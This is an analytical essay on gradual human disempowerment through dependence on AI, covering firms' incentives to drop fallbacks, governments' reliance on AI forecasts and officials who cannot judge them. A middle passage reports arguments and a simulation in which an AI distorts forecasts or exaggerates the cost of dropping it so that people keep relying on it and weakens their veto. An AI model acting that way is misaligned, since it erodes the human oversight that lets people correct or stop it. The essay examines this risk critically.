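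Culture has depended on people too, because a belief that destroys the communities holding it eventually runs out of people to spread it. AI systems could go on spreading such a belief. Governments funded by oil already have less need to listen to their citizens than governments funded by taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI profits to have a similar effect. Soldiers and police can also refuse to act against the population they come from, a limit that a government with automated forces would not face.

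These systems may not correct one another, because a remedy in one can damage another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income to replace lost wages. People can buy what they need again, but they now rely on the government for money, and it no longer relies on their taxes.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, they cannot afford land or energy because AI systems use them more productively, and humanity could die out. Neither outcome requires a forecast that society would collapse without AI, but an accurate forecast of this kind would give people another reason not to take work back from AI systems.

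Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They think limits on AI will mostly give society more time, and admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan". They also recommend better forecasting tools, including conditional prediction markets. These could help, but a society that used them to monitor its dependence would be relying on another forecasting system.

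### Why nobody wants to leave first

Firms that use AI less can lose business to those that use it more. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites randomised experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and elsewhere, in which an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, though the results varied a lot. If a firm with that average gain had its developers work without AI a fifth of the time to keep their skills, it would complete about 4% fewer tasks. That is a small loss, but in a competitive market it may be enough to drive customers away.

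An example with invented numbers shows how two firms can both end up without a fallback. Each firm has a base profit of 10 a year, and a fallback costs 1. If only one firm drops its fallback, it cuts its prices and takes 4 in profit from the other. AI fails in one year out of ten, and a firm without a fallback then loses 30, or 3 a year on average. The table shows one firm's average profit.

| | Rival keeps its fallback | Rival drops its fallback |
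|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its fallback | 9 | 5 |
| Firm drops its fallback | 11 | 7 |

The firm earns 2 more by dropping its fallback, whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore drop their fallbacks and earn 7 each, although each would earn 9 if both kept them. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) finds the same structure among individual AI users. Each person adapts sensibly to the technology, but together they lower everyone's shared standards of knowledge. Hila argues that better communication and institutional rules can prevent this by committing people to one another.

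A regulator could solve the firms' problem by fining any firm without a fallback more than 2 a year. The firms might also solve it themselves if they compete year after year. Suppose each firm keeps its fallback until the other drops theirs, then drops its own permanently. A firm that drops its fallback first gains 2 this year but loses 2 in every later year, so keeping the fallback is worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's.

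Both solutions require someone to check whether a fallback works. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the fine and reassure its rival with an untested exit plan, while saving most of the cost.

The dilemma also weakens if customers reward preparation. If a firm with a fallback could earn an extra 20 or more in a year when its rival's AI failed, it would do at least as well keeping the fallback as dropping it when the rival had dropped its own. This would not work if customers had to sign long contracts or forgave a failure that hit most of the industry.

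Countries face a harder version of this problem because no authority can fine them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. A finance ministry has some protection because no rival can take over its work, but its government may still not want to pay for a fallback that other governments do without.

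### Honest warnings and learned reliance

An honest predictor can remove the option of stopping without making a mistake. Suppose officials in the worked case discover a fault in the predictor that will lower output by 10 a year. If they look only one year ahead, they will drop the predictor if they find the fault in the first two years, when the forecast loss from withdrawal is below 10, and keep it if they find the fault in the next two, when the loss is above 10. The fault is the same size in all four years, so the decision changes only because the forecast loss from withdrawal grows.

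This happens only if reliance grows in response to the warnings, nobody has built an adequate fallback, and the reason to stop arrives late. Training the AI better would not prevent it, because the forecasts are already correct. Looking further ahead would help, since the harm from withdrawal shrinks as the ministry rebuilds its skills, whereas the fault continues if the system stays in use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a related point about timing, predicting that economic and strategic pressure will lead society into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

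An honest predictor could also be part of the solution. Some critics of the disempowerment scenario expect people to ask trustworthy AI systems where a given way of governing would lead, and avoid those that would leave humans powerless. The ministry's official could ask what the withdrawal loss will be in five years if reliance continues to grow. The official would have to ask early, though, and in the firms' dilemma even a perfect answer would not change what each firm gains by dropping its fallback.

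A predictor might also learn to make people rely on it more. For example, it could exaggerate the harm of giving it up, or give advice that is useful only with more advice later. This can happen only if training or product decisions reward continued use, the predictor can affect how much people rely on it, and users do not notice.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that almost any goal could give an AI a reason to make itself hard to drop, because the AI is less likely to achieve its goal if people might stop it. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of working if nobody interferes, and a 25% chance of being stopped. Its overall chance of success is 60%. If the AI reduces the chance of being stopped to 5%, the plan's chance of success rises to 76%.

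In this argument, people's ability to stop an AI is distinct from their willingness to do so. Dependence can reduce their willingness without reducing their ability, and it doesn't have to make anyone worse off. Like Asimov's Machines, an AI that valued only human welfare could leave people with a veto they never dared to use. The incentive applies only if the AI has a way to weaken the veto whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

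This argument is theoretical and does not show that any AI has learned to behave this way. Rubi Hudson's simulation comes closer to showing this. Its models learned to distort forecasts to influence a decision-maker, but they could not influence whether the decision-maker kept using them.

Growing reliance is weak evidence that an AI has learned to encourage it, because people also came to rely on GPS, which cannot learn. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that people who let language models think for them may lose both the skill and the motivation to solve problems themselves. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI developers have neglected loss of skill and addiction, and proposes encouraging users to disengage. Both problems could arise even if no AI had learned to cause them. Hila notes that companies can also design chatbots to foster emotional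 dependence, in which case the designers would be the ones seeking reliance.

Researchers could test this directly by training two versions of a predictor and rewarding only one for continued use. They could then compare each version's forecasts of what would happen if it were withdrawn with what happened when some offices worked without it, and check whether the rewarded version was less helpful to staff who wanted to learn the work.

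### Substitutes, resistance and the comparison with electricity

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* explains why the scenario could hold even if substitutes appear, as they did for the Pentagon. An organisation can depend on a software platform, on a provider of computing infrastructure, or on the AI models and tools it uses to produce software. A company with three AI suppliers may still have nobody who can repair its programs without AI.

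Substitutes make a catastrophe less likely, though, because all the suppliers would have to fail, or become too dangerous to use, at about the same time. A flaw common to many models or a war that cut off the supply of chips could cause this.

People could also go back to doing the work themselves. Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegates this work for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their claim assumes the same implausibly slow relearning as their estimate for individuals.

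Voters may resist before a society reaches that point. People who lose their jobs to AI can still vote, and governments still need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI will weaken both sources of influence, but this would take time, and resistance could work in the meantime. Bales concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting AI to become that powerful is speculative. The AI researcher Andrew Critch is far more worried. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control of the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. This is a personal judgement, and there is no record of similar cases to check it against.

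Another reply is that people never had much control to lose. A majority of voters today cannot simply order a company to close a data centre. In Asimov's story, when Byerley says that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it "never had any", because economic forces and wars had always decided that future. This is partly true, but economic forces still had to work through people, who could strike, refuse orders or stop buying.

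Some researchers think the answer is *corrigible* AI, which accepts correction and acts as part of a larger whole instead of pursuing its own ends. A discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* includes the argument that this would address the problem quite directly, along with a note that Kulveit and colleagues disagree. Corrigibility would deal with an AI that resists being stopped, but it would not help two competing firms if neither could use its working off switch without losing ground to the other.

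The comparison with electricity is the hardest objection to answer. Modern societies would collapse without electric power, yet hardly anyone thinks they should therefore use less of it. A large enough benefit can justify a large withdrawal loss, as with the highly useful predictor in the worked case.

But people can easily tell when the power is off, and hospitals keep generators for when it is. A bad forecast looks much like a good one, so a society could keep depending on AI advice long after the advice stopped being worth following. Governments could also rely on AI for advice about how much to use AI, a problem that doesn't arise with electricity. The comparison is a good defence of depending on AI for tasks whose results people can check, such as reading a scan when a biopsy will follow, but a weaker defence of depending on it to decide what a country should do.

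### Officials who cannot judge or refuse advice

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Officials would still sign the decisions, but it is fair to blame them for a bad decision only if they could have recognised that it was bad and refused to make it. They cannot recognise a bad decision if they have lost the skill to assess a forecast, and they cannot refuse to make it if they have nothing to use in place of the AI system.

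In Asimov's story, for example, Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the late canal, says he followed the Machine's calculations exactly and that its answer changed afterwards. His superiors run his data through the Machine again, get a different answer, and offer him a lower position. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth. But the only evidence against him came from the system he was accusing, and nobody could do the calculation without it.

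The volume of work can have a similar effect. Jin warns in *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* that AI could flood government agencies with enough input to paralyse them. An agency might then need AI just to read and summarise its post, and its staff would struggle to check whether the summaries were fair. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that mistakes are also harder to detect in ethical judgements and other decisions with no clearly correct answer. Many political decisions are of this kind.

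The risk of blame makes this dependence worse, because an official who follows the AI's advice and fails can cite that advice in their defense, while one who rejects it and fails cannot. Even officials who have kept their skills may therefore approve recommendations they doubt.

It would be fairer to hold officials responsible for letting the dependence develop. The minister who cut the budget for economists had a real choice, even if the official who later approves a forecast does not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that what matters is whether people can reverse delegation in practice. Parliament could check this by asking a minister to report each year when staff last prepared a budget without the predictor, how long it took and how much worse that budget was.

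A ministry could also test whether its officials catch bad recommendations by occasionally giving them some that it knows to be bad. If they reject only five out of fifty, their approval of real recommendations is a weak safeguard. Even officials who spot every error need another way to make the decision. On the day a budget is due, an official who sees that the forecast is wrong but has no other will probably use it anyway.
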